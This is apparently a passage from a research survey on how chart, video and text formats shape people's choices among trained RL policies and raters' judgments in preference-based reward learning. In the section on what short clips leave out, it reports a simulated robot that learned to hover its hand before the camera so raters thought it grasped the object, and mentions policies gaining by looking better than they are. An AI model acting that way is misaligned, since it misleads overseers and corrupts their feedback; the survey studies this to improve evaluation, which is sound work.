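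The choices made without a decoy provide a cleaner test of format, which the researchers do not discuss. The same two options appeared in five displays, and the target's share ranged from 48% in scatterplots to 58% in two-sided bars. Chance would produce a spread like that about three times in ten. But the groups are small enough that there could easily be a real difference of 10 points, so the data don't show that format affects ordinary two-way choices, but they don't rule out an effect large enough to matter to a designer.

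### Scatterplots full of dominated options

*The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2016), the first study of decoys in charts, had similar results. It asked 305 people to choose between a cleaner gym and one with more varied machines, shown in a table or a scatterplot. Some saw a decoy near the cleaner gym, some near the varied gym, and some saw none. Moving the decoy from one gym to the other shifted choices by about 15 percentage points in the table and 22 in the scatterplot. The researchers had planned to test whether these effects differed, but dropped the test because it needed groups of equal size. With about 50 people per group, the 7-point difference could easily be due to chance, and Jeong and colleagues later found a difference in the opposite direction.

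Without a decoy, 31% of their participants who read the table chose the varied gym, compared with 45% of those who saw the scatterplot. This difference largely disappears in the full sample, where the figures are 40% and 39%.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported a sharper contrast in 2014. Adding a decoy nearly doubled the target's share when the gambles were in a table, but the effect disappeared when a wheel showed the chance of winning. The prize was a number in both versions, so the wheel changed the display of only one attribute.

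People who choose policies usually face more than three options. Many researchers expected decoys to stop working in larger sets because dominance is hard to spot in a long table, though it is easier to spot in a scatterplot. In their second experiment, Dimara and colleagues showed people scatterplots of about 20 lottery tickets, plotting the chance of winning against the prize, and paid small bonuses for winning tickets. Only two tickets in each plot were worth considering, for example an 83% chance of $12 and a 50% chance of $20. Each pair appeared twice, once with dominated tickets clustered near the ticket more likely to win and once with them clustered near the ticket with the bigger prize.

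People chose the same ticket both times in 69% of pairs. In 23% they switched to the ticket beside the cloud of decoys, and in 8% they switched away from it. On average, people chose the ticket more likely to win 15 percentage points more often when the cloud was beside it (95% interval 10 to 22). This average excludes the 27% of participants who always chose the ticket most likely to win, because the researchers judged their preference too strong for a decoy to change. Including them would lower the average to about 10 points.

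Following the cloud can be reasonable. A buyer who sees many inferior houses of one type may correctly infer that the market for that type is larger. Someone choosing a robot might take a crowd of inferior policies near Robot A as a hint about what retraining would produce. With lottery tickets the cloud meant nothing, and only 4 of the 65 people who answered a question about it had thought of a reason for the cloud while choosing. The cloud may have drawn people's attention and made the lone competitor easy to miss. The same team's earlier experiment with real datasets was inconclusive, and the team suspects that the effect is small outside artificial examples like this one.

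Multi-objective reinforcement learning software usually discards dominated policies before anyone sees them, but a scatterplot shows only two objectives at a time, so a Pareto-optimal policy can still look dominated. Suppose the robot with 11 minutes and 5 near-collisions also uses half as much energy as the others. It is Pareto-optimal and stays in the set, yet in the plot of minutes against near-collisions it sits just behind Robot A and looks like a decoy. A scatterplot matrix of policies with five objectives will contain many such points. The proposal from the wheat and wine workshops to draw the discarded results behind the optimal ones would add real decoys, which could pull viewers towards whichever side is more crowded.

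### Outlining or deleting to weaken the pull

Two later experiments with the same lottery tickets did test the difference between displays. *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2018) first tested an orange outline around the two tickets worth considering. The cloud shifted choices by 11 points among the 100 people who saw the ordinary plot and by 5 points among the 107 who saw the outlines. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from −1 to 12, so the outlines probably weakened the effect, but may not have. People with outlines finished in about 2 minutes, compared with nearly 9 for the others, and picked a dominated ticket more often, which suggests that some of them were rushing.

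In the second experiment, 101 people had to delete unwanted tickets until one remained. The pull fell from 8 points to 1.3, and the interval for this reduction runs from 2 to 11. This is the firmest evidence in this group of studies that a chart tool's design can change which option people choose. However, deleting tickets is also a different way of answering, so the effect is not purely one of display.

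The researchers had hoped that people would delete the decoys and then weigh the last two tickets. Some did, but in 65% of trials people deleted one of the two good tickets while decoys remained, and in 30% they did so very early. Those people may have decided first and then deleted the rest. It is also possible that the method works by slowing people down, since it took 14 minutes on average, compared with 6.5 for ordinary clicking. Someone choosing a policy to run for years could spare the time, but deleting several hundred policies by hand would be tedious.

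Neither remedy addresses the *compromise effect*, people's tendency to avoid extremes and pick a middle option. It can occur even when every option is Pareto-optimal, as long as one of them is in the middle. If a chart shows Robots A, B and C, the compromise is C, with 12 minutes and 3 near-collisions. If the designer leaves out A and adds a robot that is slower and safer than B, B becomes the compromise.

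### Axis range and order

Robot B's bar for delivery time is 1.4 times as tall as Robot A's if the axis starts at zero, and three times as tall if it starts at 8 minutes. The crowdsourced experiments in *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2019) measured how starting the axis above zero affects how large a difference looks. The charts had little context, and the researchers left the effect on decisions to future work. The gap in minutes may look bigger to a viewer who still wants the same robot, particularly if the numbers are printed beside the bars.

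Parallel coordinates plots make this harder to avoid because designers commonly fit each axis to the data, as in the hotel experiment. Every axis then starts at the worst value on offer, which can hide how large each gap is. The best evidence that this could affect choices is still indirect. The students who rated a test score very differently once they knew the range read that range as numbers rather than on a chart.

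There is even less evidence on order. Lurie and Mason argued in 2007 that decoys have more influence when a display groups information by attribute than when it groups it by option. People in the hotel experiment could not rearrange the axes, because the experimenters wanted everyone to see the same layout. Dimara and colleagues suspected that people might give more weight to variety if it came first in the table, so they shuffled rows, columns and axes at random. That removes order as a source of bias, and their published data could also show whether order mattered. With 305 people choosing between two gyms, a large effect of order would be visible.

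## Experiments comparing animations, charts and written summaries of trained agents

Participants in the hotel and lottery experiments could learn all they needed about an option from a few numbers. With a trained agent, people also need to know how it behaves, and the full record of its behaviour is far too long to watch. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning have developed several ways to condense these records, and some have tested which ones people understand and like. Most of their participants answered questions about agents rather than choosing between them.

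### Condensing a long record

The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, dates from 2018. The software runs the agent many times in simulation and scores how important each situation is. For every action it could take, the agent has an estimate, called a *Q-value*, of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. In the original version,

importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value.

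A large gap means that a bad choice would have serious consequences. The software keeps the situations with the largest gaps, adds the moments just before and after each one, and joins them into a video. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also skips situations that closely resemble ones it has already picked.

Such a video is meant to overrepresent critical moments, so viewers can't use it to judge how often anything happens. Clips picked at random usually miss rare events. Highlights of two agents are also hard to compare, because the Q-values depend on what each agent's training penalised. Suppose training penalised each near-collision as heavily as 40 minutes of delay for Robot A and 300 minutes for Robot B. Both robots meet a person in a doorway, where squeezing past saves half a minute but adds a 1% chance of a near-collision. Both later reach a junction where one route takes a minute longer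 than the other.

At the doorway, Robot A's penalty is 0.4 for squeezing past a person and 0.5 for waiting, a gap of 0.1. The gap at the junction is 1, so Robot A's highlight shows the junction. Robot B's penalty at the doorway is 3 for squeezing past and 0.5 for waiting, a gap of 2.5, so its highlight shows the doorway. An owner who watches one highlight of each robot sees A take the quick route and B wait for a person, but never sees A squeeze past anyone.

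Another approach is to show one typical run, as Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) do for teams of robots in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each moment by yes-or-no facts, such as whether a robot has found the victim, and count how often the team moves from one combination of facts to another. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a shortest-path algorithm can find the most probable run by minimizing the sum of −log(probability). In a search-and-rescue example with three robots, this reduces 63 combinations and 577 possible moves to a path through 8 combinations. A chart then lists only the completed tasks, with a row for each robot and a column for each stage. It shows that a flying robot and a ground robot rescue the victim, two ground robots clear an obstacle, and the flying robot puts out a fire.

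Even the most probable run may be uncommon. If a run has five forks and the team takes the likelier branch 70% of the time at each, the most probable run happens only 17% of the time. For the delivery robots, a clip of the most probable run would almost certainly leave out near-collisions, as most single clips do.

A third option is a written summary. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes SySLLM, which uses rules to turn every step into a sentence, for example that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left and moves forward. A language model (GPT-4 Turbo) then reads the sentences from 50 runs and writes several candidate summaries. If the record is too long, the model summarises parts of it and then summarises those summaries. The software measures how far each candidate's meaning is from the average of all the candidates and keeps one at a middling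 distance, to avoid a summary that is too general or too detailed.

### Charts and animations of the same run

Boggess and colleagues recruited 116 people through university mailing lists and paid them a bonus for correct answers. Each person answered two questions using a chart of a team's most probable run and two similar questions using an animation of such a run. The researchers randomly assigned the questions to the two formats.

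People answered an average of 1.8 of the 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. The published significance test treats all 464 answers as independent, although each person gave four of them. This overstates the certainty of the result, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. One question was which robots have to take part in removing an obstacle. The chart lists those robots, while someone watching the animation has to notice which ones are beside the obstacle when it disappears. A question about how close the robots came to each other would favour the animation, because the chart doesn't show distance. The experiment is good evidence that a chart works better than an animation when the chart's designer has already picked out the facts people will need.

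A gap in understanding this large could change choices a lot. Suppose that 10% of people who see a chart of the delivery robots, and 55% of those who see an animation, don't learn that Robot A has more near-collisions and so treat the two robots as equally safe. In the choice model, the baseline person picks A 43% of the time when they know the scores and 77% of the time when they see no difference in safety. A's share would then be 46% with the chart and just over 60% with the animation, though nobody's priorities had changed. This assumes that people who get it wrong see no difference in safety. The effect would be different if they guessed at random which robot was safer, and Boggess and colleagues report how many answers were correct but not which mistakes people made.

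### Understanding a display and liking it

The participants did not seem to notice how much more they had learned from the chart. They rated both formats on seven qualities, and the chart scored reliably higher only on completeness (whether a format gave all the information needed). The animation had slightly higher average ratings for understanding, reliability and trust, though those differences could easily be chance. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed watching the robots move and complete their tasks.

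Rating scales like these sometimes do detect differences. The same participants also compared two kinds of written answer to questions such as when the flying robot rescues the victim. Focused answers mentioned only the relevant robots and facts, while the others included irrelevant ones and could leave out the fact that two robots had to cooperate. People averaged 5.2 of 6 questions right with the focused answers and 2.3 with the others, and they rated the focused answers higher on all seven qualities. Perhaps people can tell a clear text from a confusing one but are worse at judging how much they have learned from different media.

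*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* found a similar gap between two static displays. Its 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with a table of which robots do which tasks plus a list of ordering rules, compared with 3.1 with flowcharts of each robot side by side. Among the ratings, again only completeness differed, even though participants learned how many questions they had got right before rating the displays. The researchers suspect this is because people were used to flowcharts. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more, compared with about a quarter in the 2022 study, so it may have missed a moderate preference for the table.

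In a study by Admoni and colleagues, people clearly liked one format more but did not show that they understood it better. The 192 online participants saw agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. One agent could see a 7-by-7 area and headed for its goal, one could see only a 3-by-3 area, and one moved at random.

The researchers measured liking by showing each person a two-minute video of an agent, followed by a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video in random order. People rated the text higher on all eight qualities, and 75.5% said it reflected the agent's policy better. To measure understanding, the researchers gave each person only one kind of summary and asked them to find the matching agent among three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their results did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. With roughly 96 people per group, the test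 could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more, so either format may have a smaller advantage. For the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were more confident in their answer.

The study's design may have favoured the text when people gave their preferences. They had just watched two minutes of the agent, so a second video mostly repeated what they had seen, while the text added an interpretation. An owner who had not seen a robot act might value a video more. The matching task may instead have favoured the highlights, because people who watched them could compare video with video, while readers had to imagine what the text described.

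The added interpretation is also a risk. One participant noticed the agent turning at corners for no obvious reason and wrote that "the summary explains why". But the language model had information only about what the agent could see and what it did, so any reason in the summary was a guess. Readers can't tell which sentences are guesses.

Admoni and colleagues compared the model's summaries with summaries by graduate students who had experience training agents. For each agent, three students each watched a two-minute video and wrote a summary. The researchers split every summary into single claims and compared them by hand, giving half credit for a partial match. On average, the model's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students' judgments supported 84% of the model's. Coverage was lowest, at 69%, for the goal-directed agent that unlocks doors. Every student rejected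 the claim that an agent frequently checks for walls in its path. These percentages are rough because the model had read dozens of runs that the students had not seen, so some of its unsupported claims may have been true.

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is defensible. The published extract for the short-sighted agent describes it as efficient at identifying keys and doors and correct in using them, but the agent failed in 23% of its runs. A summary of the delivery robot Robot A could mislead in the same way by calling it quick and careful around people. Written summaries used to compare policies should therefore probably include the scores, since readers seem to like and trust the text whether or not it gives them enough information.

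A designer would probably pick the written summary after asking owners which format they preferred, but would pick the chart after testing their comprehension with questions like those of Boggess and colleagues. A format that owners like could also make them more certain of a choice without making the choice better informed.

### Clips with scores for each objective

Clips leave viewers to work out an agent's priorities for themselves, and people do this in different ways. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two ways of inferring a policy from clips. A viewer can infer what goals would explain the behaviour, as in *inverse reinforcement learning*, or assume that the agent will do the same in similar situations, as in *imitation learning*. In simulations, clips chosen for one method gave worse results when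 the viewer used the other. In an experiment, people used different methods in different contexts, and choosing clips to match the method they used could improve their performance.

Two owners might watch the same clip of Robot B waiting at a doorway, and one might infer that the robot avoids people and expect it to be careful in the loading bay too, while the other learns only that it waits at doorways. They may then choose different robots even if their priorities are the same.

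A more direct approach is to display the priorities next to the clips. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents that keep a separate Q-value for each part of the reward and pick the action with the highest total. Their display shows each of these Q-values as a bar. If a car's "change lane" bar is the tallest, the reward for changing lanes contributes most to its decision.

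Their two experiments asked people to work out the priorities of simulated drivers on a motorway and of agents that play the video game Pacman. One driver, for example, earned 8 points for staying in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up, while another earned 1, 5 and 8 for the same actions. Each participant saw either highlights or situations the agent met often, with or without the bars.

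The bars helped people identify priorities in both experiments. Highlights helped in Pacman, though less than the bars did, and combining the two was most useful when agents' priorities differed only slightly. The groups with bars saw still images while the groups without them saw short videos, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bars. The bars helped even though they replaced motion, which suggests that people learn more from scores than from movement about what an agent is trying to achieve.

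In Pacman, the bars may have had a built-in advantage. The points for each event did not show an agent's priorities, because a maze contains many ordinary pills and few ghosts. An agent with equal weights on every part of the reward therefore concentrated on pills worth 1 point each, although a ghost was worth at least 20. Septon and colleagues had to determine the correct answers by watching several full games along with the Q-values, so participants who had the bars saw the same kind of evidence that the researchers had used to define those answers.

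Showing people weights can also mislead them. Anyone who read only the points or the weights for one of the Pacman agents would have guessed wrong about what it does.

Bars like these are better for understanding one agent than for comparing two. If each bar includes the penalty that the agent learned from, Robot A's bar for near-collisions is 0.04 expected near-collisions per delivery × a penalty of 40 = 1.6, and Robot B's is 0.01 × 300 = 3. Robot B would look almost twice as bad on near-collisions although it has a quarter as many, so an owner choosing between them needs the counts.

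### Explaining a plan by what it gives up

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, describe a robot that explains its route through a building in writing. The route has to balance travel time, collisions, and intrusion into areas where people work. The robot compares its route with other Pareto-optimal ones by filling in a template with how much another route would improve one objective and worsen another, and adds that it decided the gain was not worth the loss. In the paper's example, the other route is 5 minutes shorter but has 0.4 more expected collisions. Rejecting that route implies that avoiding one collision is worth at least 12.5 minutes, a tradeoff rate that a user can agree or disagree with.

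The wording depends on the kind of objective. The robot reports minutes and collisions as numbers. Intrusion has no natural unit, and a total of arbitrary penalty points would have no clear meaning, so the robot reports the number of places where it will be somewhat or very intrusive.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people judge a plan against their own priorities by asking participants whether the robot's plan was the best one available for the user's preferences. The explanations significantly improved both the accuracy of these judgments and people's confidence in them. This task is closer to choosing a policy than the task of naming which robot removes an obstacle. But it assumes there is a right answer, so it tests whether people can apply a set of preferences, not whether the explanation affects those preferences.

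The choice of which alternatives to mention could affect the tradeoffs people state. For each objective, one method looks for a policy that improves it by at least a set amount while doing as well as possible on the others. Suppose the software has picked Robot B, which takes 14 minutes and has 1 near-collision per 100 deliveries. The other options are A (10 minutes, 4 near-collisions) and C (12 minutes, 3 near-collisions). If the alternative has to save at least 2 minutes, the method selects C, because C has fewer near-collisions than A. If it has to save at least 3 minutes, only A qualifies.

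An owner who would accept up to 1.2 extra minutes per near-collision avoided should prefer A. Compared with C, Robot B takes 2 more minutes and avoids 2 near-collisions, or 1 minute each, so the owner accepts B. Compared with A, Robot B takes 4 more minutes and avoids 3, or 1.33 minutes each, so the owner rejects B. The explanation is accurate either way, but the size of the improvement the designer asked for determines whether this owner ends up with the right robot. Showing several alternatives for each objective would reduce the problem but make the explanation longer.

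The template also ends with the robot's verdict that the gain is "not worth" the loss. An owner who has not yet settled on a rate might adopt the robot's. Researchers could test this by giving some people the comparison without the last sentence and seeing whether more of them choose another route.

### Showing a whole set of policies

Explaining one plan by a few alternatives leaves most of the Pareto-optimal set unseen. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, group similar policies so that a person can look at a few groups instead of hundreds of policies. They describe each policy by its value vector and by the five most important situations that HIGHLIGHTS finds in 50 runs. An algorithm then searches for groups whose members have similar scores, similar behaviour or a mixture of both, and the user can choose how much each counts. Technical users can study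 the groups themselves, and the researchers suggest showing everyone else one representative policy from each group.

In a simulated motorway task with 12 Pareto-optimal policies, grouping by scores and grouping by behaviour gave very different groups. On a scale where 1 means identical groups, most agreement scores were close to 0, the level expected from chance. Of three fast policies with similar scores, two overtook quickly and flexibly, while the third always kept a long way behind the car in front.

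This seems to conflict with the finding by Mone and colleagues that policies with similar scores mostly behave alike in two simulated walking and running tasks. Driving in traffic may allow more styles than running does. The method may also exaggerate the differences, because it compares the most important situation of one policy with the most important situation of another, then the second most important of each, and so on. Two policies with the same five situations, ranked differently, would count as different. Twelve policies are also very few to group.

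The grouping determines which policies a non-technical user sees. If policies are grouped by score, a more aggressive driver may be shown in place of the cautious one. A person who would have chosen the cautious driver can then only choose a different speed. *Navigating Trade-offs* reports no tests with users.

Rajapakse and colleagues also report none for TREX, which describes the behaviours behind a tradeoff. Their software records an agent's runs at given weights, cuts the runs into short segments and groups similar ones. It then trains one copy of the agent on all the segments, and one more copy for each group, with that group left out. If a copy trained without a behaviour is faster but uses more energy, the behaviour presumably saved energy but reduced speed. For the HalfCheetah robot with equal weights on speed and energy saving, the results were as follows, where higher is better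 on both.

| Segments used in training | Speed score | Energy-saving score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without small, slow hops | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without one group of long strides | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without another group of long strides | 1,273 | 2,360 |

The results for the hops and the last group fit the expectation that short steps save energy and long strides gain speed. The third row does not, since removing a group of long strides made the robot faster. A user who saw clips labelled "long strides" would guess wrong about what that group contributes. The copy trained on all the segments was also about 10% slower than the original agent, so some of these differences may come from the copying. Written descriptions can also easily get the direction of an effect wrong. In their discussion, Rajapakse and colleagues write that removing the hops saved energy and reduced speed,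 which is the opposite of their own figures.

None of these studies showed people the same Pareto-optimal policies in two or more formats and compared which policies they chose or what weights they gave. Septon and colleagues varied the format but asked people to identify an agent's priorities. Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations by measuring how accurately people judged plans against preferences. Osika and colleagues suggest such a comparison as a next step, in which participants would see the tradeoffs together with information about groups and behaviour, and researchers would test which format leads to better decisions.

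The 12 motorway policies would suit such an experiment because they all avoid collisions well, which leaves mainly a choice between driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. One group could choose from a scatterplot of the two scores, another from highlight clips and a third from written summaries. The researchers would also have to ask people for their reasons, because someone who watches the clips and picks a slower policy may have liked the distance it keeps from other cars, which neither score measures. A model fitted to the two scores would give speed a lower weight because of that choice.

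## Studies of raters who judge robot and game behaviour from video clips

Researchers also show people, called *raters*, clips of agents that are still learning. They fit a *reward model* to the raters' answers and use it to train the agents further. A misleading clip can do more damage here than in a choice between finished policies. Someone who picks the wrong delivery robot from a video still gets one of the robots on offer, but a reward model fitted to misled raters' answers can steer training towards behaviour that nobody would have offered as an option.

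### From clips to a reward model

Earlier researchers had taught agents fairly simple tasks by having people compare whole runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short clips instead, and got the method to work on Atari games and simulated robots.

The agent begins by acting at random. Software cuts its behaviour into clips of 1 to 2 seconds and shows a rater two of them. The rater picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the comparison. The reward model, a neural network, predicts a reward for every moment of a clip, and these predictions add up to a total, R, for the whole clip. The researchers assumed that

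P(rater prefers clip 1) = 0.9 × σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05,

where σ is the logistic function from the choice model. If the totals are 3 and 2, the rater should prefer clip 1 about 71% of the time. If they are 12 and 2, the figure is 95% and can go no higher, because the formula allows for raters who answer at random one time in ten, however obvious the better clip is.

The researchers fit the reward model by adjusting its network to make the raters' answers as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the agent trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can. As its behaviour changes, the software cuts new clips for the raters, favouring pairs for which several copies of the reward model make different predictions. When the researchers instead collected all the answers at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys.

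A typical comparison took raters 3 to 5 seconds. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of blocks, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

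### What a short clip leaves out

These results show that clips can convey a known aim. They provide little evidence about raters' own tradeoffs, because the instructions set the tradeoffs and left the display little room to change them. For the one-legged hopper, raters had to put movement to the right first and use height only to break near-ties. For a robot arm reaching for a target, they had to rate being close for a while and then far away as worse than staying at a middling distance throughout.

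Christiano and colleagues removed the standard penalty on large torques (strong turning forces at the joints) from their robotics tasks because raters cannot see torque in a video. For the same reason, someone who cares about wear or electricity use cannot express that concern by comparing clips. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), participants who compared videos of a robot arm moving cans said they would have considered power use and contact force if they had been given the information. A reward model fitted to their answers could pick up a concern for energy only by accident, for instance if they disliked jerky movements that also used more power.

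Rare events are a different problem, because a clip can show them but usually doesn't. Suppose a researcher cuts Robot A's 10-minute deliveries into 1.5-second clips, which gives 400 clips per delivery. Robot A has 4 near-collisions per 100 deliveries, so if each fits inside a single clip, one clip in 10,000 contains a near-collision. A rater who makes 700 comparisons sees 1,400 clips and has a 13% chance of seeing at least one near-collision. The viewers in the choice model watched whole deliveries, so they were far better informed about near-collisions.

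The real method gives raters more information than this. The agent starts out acting at random, and a quarter of the comparisons in the robotics tasks came from that stage. An untrained delivery robot would bump into things constantly, so raters would have many chances to object. They could teach it that collisions are bad, but it would be much harder to teach it how many minutes to give up to cut near-collisions from 4 to 1 per 100 deliveries. Raters also could not see how many minutes a delivery takes. A clip shows how fast the robot is moving, and a robot waiting for someone to pass looks as if it is doing nothing.

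A clip can also mislead raters about what the robot did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters approved, and training reinforced the behaviour. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

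This is a format effect, because the task and the question stayed the same while a change to the picture changed which behaviour raters would reward. OpenAI gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The case differs from an ordinary optical illusion because training searches for behaviour that earns approval. Suppose a real attempt to grasp the object looks successful 60% of the time, and hovering in front of it looks successful 90% of the time. Raters who compare the two will mostly prefer the hovering, and an agent that tries it by chance once in a thousand attempts will soon do little else. This is enough to produce the faults that Lang and colleagues derived mathematically, in which a policy gains by looking better than it is. The white lines fixed this illusion, and a second camera presumably would have too, but either remedy depends on somebody noticing the problem.

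### Clip length, order and speed

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more useful information per clip but less per frame. Raters needed some time just to understand the situation in a very short clip, while for longer clips, rating time grew in proportion to length. The researchers therefore used clips of roughly the shortest length for which this was true. In Atari games, longer clips were also often easier to compare because they gave more context.

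The researchers also tested single frames in place of clips on the robotics tasks, and found they would have needed significantly more comparisons to do as well. Software that knew the true reward supplied the answers in this test, so the result reflects how much information each answer carries, not what people can see in a frame. The researchers judged clip length by how much it helped training, and did not ask whether longer clips changed which behaviour raters preferred. Longer clips probably would sometimes change those preferences. Raters can judge a robot's speed from one second of video, but they might need thirty seconds to see that a detour avoided a crowded corridor.

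Longer videos take a lot of attention. In the first of Lyu and colleagues' studies, 12 people each compared 36 pairs of full pick-and-place runs in an average of 15.4 minutes, or about 26 seconds a pair. That is several times as long as the contractors needed for clips of a second or two. Participants expected to tire if they had many more pairs to compare, and tired raters would answer more noisily.

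Studies also differ in whether raters see the clips together. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), participants watched two clips of about 2 seconds one after the other, then said which they preferred or called them equal. The task was to swing a pole upright, and the instructions defined the better clip as the one in which the pole swung higher. Because the rule was simple and the clips were short, showing them in sequence probably made little difference. With half-minute clips of two delivery robots, raters would have to compare the second robot with their memory of the first. This is closer to judging each robot alone, and Hsee found that people who judge options alone neglect whatever is hard to judge that way.

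Playback speed affects how well people think they can keep up. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) asked people about their experience of having to judge every action of a game-playing agent at three speeds.

| Time per game step | Comfort, from 1 to 7 | Said they marked every action correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 5.4 | 40% |
| 1 second | 4.9 | 26% |
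| 0.5 seconds | 3.9 | 14% |

Most raters said they would need between 1.5 and 3 seconds or more per step to label everything correctly. These are their own estimates and may be wrong, but it is plausible that raters make fewer mistakes when they have more time. Researchers speed videos up to save money on raters. This also makes a robot look faster than it is, and perhaps more dangerous when it passes someone, so playback speed could change the apparent tradeoff as well as the number of mistakes.

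### Raters who preferred the lower score

Most researchers hide the score from raters. Christiano and colleagues covered the score in their Atari games with a black patch, though they did it so that the agent could not read it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues showed raters a score. Five volunteers compared side-by-side clips of a simulated robot arm learning to open a window. Above each clip was its *return*, the total of the task's own reward over the clip. The volunteers were to use the number as a loose reference when a pair was hard to judge, and to avoid ties.

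The researchers illustrate the results with a pair of clips and report that most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return in comparisons of this kind. They explain that behaviour can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to a person. They do not count how often this happened, and only five people took part. The case is still unusual in this literature because people saw both a number and a video of the same behaviour and based their choice on the video.

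The video may have misled the volunteers. A camera flattens depth, as the grasping illusion shows, so a hand that seems to be on the window handle may be a few centimetres away. Awkward movement also draws attention, so a volunteer who noticed the arm jerk may have missed that the window moved further in that clip. If so, the number was the better guide, and a reward model fitted to the volunteers' answers would favour arms that move smoothly but open fewer windows.

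Alternatively, the return may have left out something the volunteers cared about. The formula that Cao and colleagues publish for this task supports this reading. At each step, the robot earns up to 10 points based only on how close its hand is to the handle and how far the window has opened. A detour lowers the return only through the time it takes, and jerky movement does not lower it in itself. Someone living with the robot could reasonably mind both.

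The formula also allows a simpler explanation, in which neither the number nor the video is at fault. The return over a short clip depends heavily on where the clip starts. Suppose that in one clip the window is already open and the hand rests on the handle for all 50 steps, which earns the maximum of 500. In another, the robot pushes a closed window open at a steady pace. If the window has to travel 20 centimetres, this clip earns about 320, because the window is partly closed for much of it. A volunteer judging performance would sensibly pick the second clip. The published example may not have been of this kind, but random clips from a learning robot will include such pairs. The 2017 contractors received instructions that covered a version of this problem, which were not to worry about how an agent had got into its situation.

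The public formula for the return omits smoothness. Whether the volunteers also misperceived anything is unknown, and the final policies don't help to decide. Agents trained with the new method on the volunteers' answers opened the window more often than agents trained with a standard method, but the new method also started from a built-in reward for moving the hand towards the handle. Success meant only that the window opened, so a clumsy robot and a smooth one would have counted the same.

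For training, it matters a good deal whether the volunteers' disagreements with the return are errors or preferences. In simulations of a button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues reversed a random 10% of otherwise perfect answers, and an agent trained on them with a standard method succeeded only 16% of the time. With 15% reversed, it succeeded about 2% of the time. An engineer who regards the return as the truth would treat the volunteers' disagreements as errors of this sort and try to filter them out or outvote them. If the volunteers were asking for smoother movement, filtering would delete the only information their answers added to the formula.

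A small experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Everyone in the original study saw the number, so the researchers would show it to only half the raters to test whether it influences anyone. They would then explain exactly what the number counts, replay the pairs from a second angle and ask again. Raters who had misjudged how far the window moved should switch, while those who dislike clumsy movement should keep their choice.

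### Ratings that change over time

In all these studies, people compared two clips, but in some others they rate one piece of behaviour at a time, or rate continuously as the agent learns. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) examined ratings from 50 people who had each watched agents learn three games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. They continuously scored the agents between −1 and 1, for 5 minutes in bowling and 10 minutes in each of the other games. The researchers used an image-recognition model to place similar stretches of play close together on a map. Neighbouring stretches often had very different ratings, especially in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek.

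Their explanation is that raters' standards change. Early on, people reward an agent for exploring at all, and later they expect it to head for the goal. The maps show only that similar play received different ratings, which could also result from lapses of attention, slow reactions, or differences that the image model missed. A change in standards is still plausible, because Hsee's students had no fixed idea of a good score on an unfamiliar test, and someone watching a strange game can likewise compare the agent's play only with what it did recently.

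Ji and Chen reduced the effect of raters' inconsistency over time by turning ratings into comparisons. They compared every pair among 10 consecutive ratings, which cover 5 seconds and give 45 pairs, and counted differences smaller than 5% of the scale as no preference. Suppose a rater gives the same move 0.6 in the second minute and 0.1 in the ninth. A model trained to predict the ratings has to fit both numbers, while a model trained on comparisons within 5 seconds is never given a comparison between them. Agents that continued training on these comparison-based reward models did better than agents trained on the raw ratings, provided the raters' feedback was good. When the researchers also combined many raters' models by voting, the agents did well in all the games, and in the harder ones they beat agents trained on a reward that experts had designed.

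So changing how the software interpreted the same ratings improved the final policy, with no change to the display. But the short windows correct only for shifts in how generous a rater is overall. If people come to care less about exploration and more about reaching the goal, comparisons from the second and ninth minutes will still train the reward model toward different priorities. Voting also has a drawback, because it treats differences between raters as noise, although two people may sincerely want different balances between caution and speed.

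Rating clips one at a time has advantages. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that someone who compares two bad clips can't report that both are bad. Their raters put single clips into categories such as "bad" and "good", and found this less demanding and frustrating than comparing pairs. In some tests, the ratings also produced better agents. The study changed both the display (one clip or two) and the response format (a category or a choice), so its results can't separate their effects.

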